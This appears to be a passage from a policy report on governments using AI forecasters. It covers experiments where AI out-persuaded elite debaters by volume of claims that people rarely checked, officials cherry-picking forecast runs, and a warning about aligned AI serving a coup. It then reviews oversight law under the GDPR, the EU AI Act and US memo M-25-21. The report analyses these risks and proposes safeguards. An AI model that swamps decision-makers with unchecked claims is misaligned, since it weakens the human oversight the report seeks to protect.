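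The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than an unrelated chat, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Many of the debaters then trained against the AI system that had beaten them, but still lost by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

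The AI's advantage over the trained debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit, compared with 12 under it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

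An AI forecaster that defends its 62% forecast for Plan A with forty claims could convince a minister partly by the number of claims. The explanation might be just as convincing if the right figure were 50%. The minister's agreement would then be weak evidence that the forecast was right, and would add little as a safeguard.

The experiments differed in several ways from a ministry's use of AI forecasts. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, whereas a forecasting system only has to explain its forecasts. Even so, training on people's ratings may make its explanations more convincing. The participants were online volunteers, without the expert staff a ministry has. AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect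 had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a ministry might have signed the contracts for its surgical centres by then.

A ministry could limit the minister's copy of the explanation to five claims, have staff check each one, and give analysts the full version. It could also ask a second system to argue for Plan B at the same length. The result for the slowed-down AI suggests short explanations would help, but nobody appears to have tested this on officials.

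### The power of whoever runs the forecaster

An aligned forecasting system honestly answers the question it gets, but people choose the question, the options, the data, the instructions and the model, and decide which answers the minister sees. Any of these choices can affect the recommendation, even if every forecast is honest.

Suppose repeated runs of the same forecast average 62% for Plan A and 48% for Plan B, each with a standard deviation of six points. An official who prefers Plan B runs each forecast ten times and passes on the lowest figure for A and the highest for B. On average, the minister will see about 53% for Plan A and 57% for Plan B. She can't detect the selection from the two numbers, and checking the forecaster for misalignment wouldn't reveal it either.

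In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses "oversight fallacy" to mean the belief that reviewing a system's outputs keeps people accountable, even though the choices that matter came earlier, in its goals and design. He would set limits on a system before a government uses it, and require suppliers to show how they meet those limits before they win the contract.

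Governments often buy AI without much care. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) summarises an investigation by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, that found 621 contracts for AI systems in state and local government. Agencies had signed most of them without competitive bidding, and agencies without their own AI experts relied on what vendors told them. A ministry that relied on its vendor in this way would in effect let the vendor run the forecasting system.

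*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, covers the most dangerous version of this problem, warning that "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic". Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024, but an AI system that replaced them might not. The post is mainly about armies, police and surveillance, where the stakes are higher than in a choice between hospital plans.

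Several of its proposals would still help with forecasts. Forethought wants governments to log all their use of AI and keep the logs as official records, automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to outside bodies, protect whistleblowers and give auditors more capacity. A complete log would show the twenty runs behind the minister's two numbers. An even simpler safeguard would be to fix the number of runs in advance and report the median.

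Forethought also supports training government AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions. This could stop a system from helping with a coup, but it would do less to stop the official who favours Plan B, because running a forecast ten times isn't usually illegal.

### The cost of adopting AI too slowly

Safeguards can slow a government's adoption of AI, and falling behind may also weaken its control over decisions. If private hospital groups use AI forecasters to plan their bids and lobby for them, a ministry without one will struggle to check their claims. A parliament without one will likewise struggle to check the claims of a ministry that has one. Governments that wait may also adopt AI in a hurry during a crisis, with less time for testing and fewer staff who understand it.

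Forethought accepts that some of its rules could slow adoption, and prefers rules that add protection without greatly limiting what the government can do. It also wants legislators and judges to use more AI so that they can keep up with the executive.

This is a good argument for learning to use AI forecasters, but a weaker one for following their forecasts. The ministry could test a contractor's claims against its own forecasts without promising to adopt the plan with the higher number. If the opposition and the national auditor could also use the same forecaster, they could run Plan B through it themselves and find out that the minister's 57% was unusually high.

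### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green notes that, according to Britain's data regulator, a person's rubber stamp doesn't exempt a decision from the article. But the article covers decisions about individuals, and the choice between Plan A and Plan B isn't about any particular patient.

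Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

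Most of the Act's high-risk categories concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a benefit or a visa. A system that compares hospital plans doesn't clearly fit any of them, though it would probably count as high-risk if the ministry also used it to decide which patients were eligible for treatment.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, Karanicolas (2024) called a human in the loop "unsatisfactory" because the review isn't always meaningful, and complained that agencies had no clear performance standards. Karanicolas wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. The main federal documents then were a memo from the White House budget office and a voluntary risk framework from the national standards institute. The federal rules have since changed.

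In April 2025 the budget office replaced its memo with M-25-21, which directs agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and keep it under human oversight. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to important public services. On a broad reading, this could cover a forecast that an agency was bound by a rule to follow, but probably not one that officials read alongside other advice. According to Forethought, an executive order also requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, which is closer to what a policy forecaster would need.

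Rules written for decisions about individuals therefore mostly do not cover forecasts used to choose policies. Governments usually check policy in other ways, such as debates, public consultations and court review, which work best when officials can give reasons that others can challenge. If officials justified Plan A by its higher forecast, a court would have little to examine unless it could also see the evidence, the runs and the options the ministry left out.

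Green's alternative would fit policy forecasts better, because it applies when an agency adopts a system, regardless of who the decisions affect. The agency would have to justify the system in writing, show evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The health ministry would have to show that officials choose better plans with the forecasts than without them. Wisconsin couldn't show that its dropout warnings helped, even with almost ten years of data, and a ministry that made forty decisions a year would have far less. Parliament could reasonably accept weaker evidence for advisory forecasts, because a minister can stop using them without changing a law.
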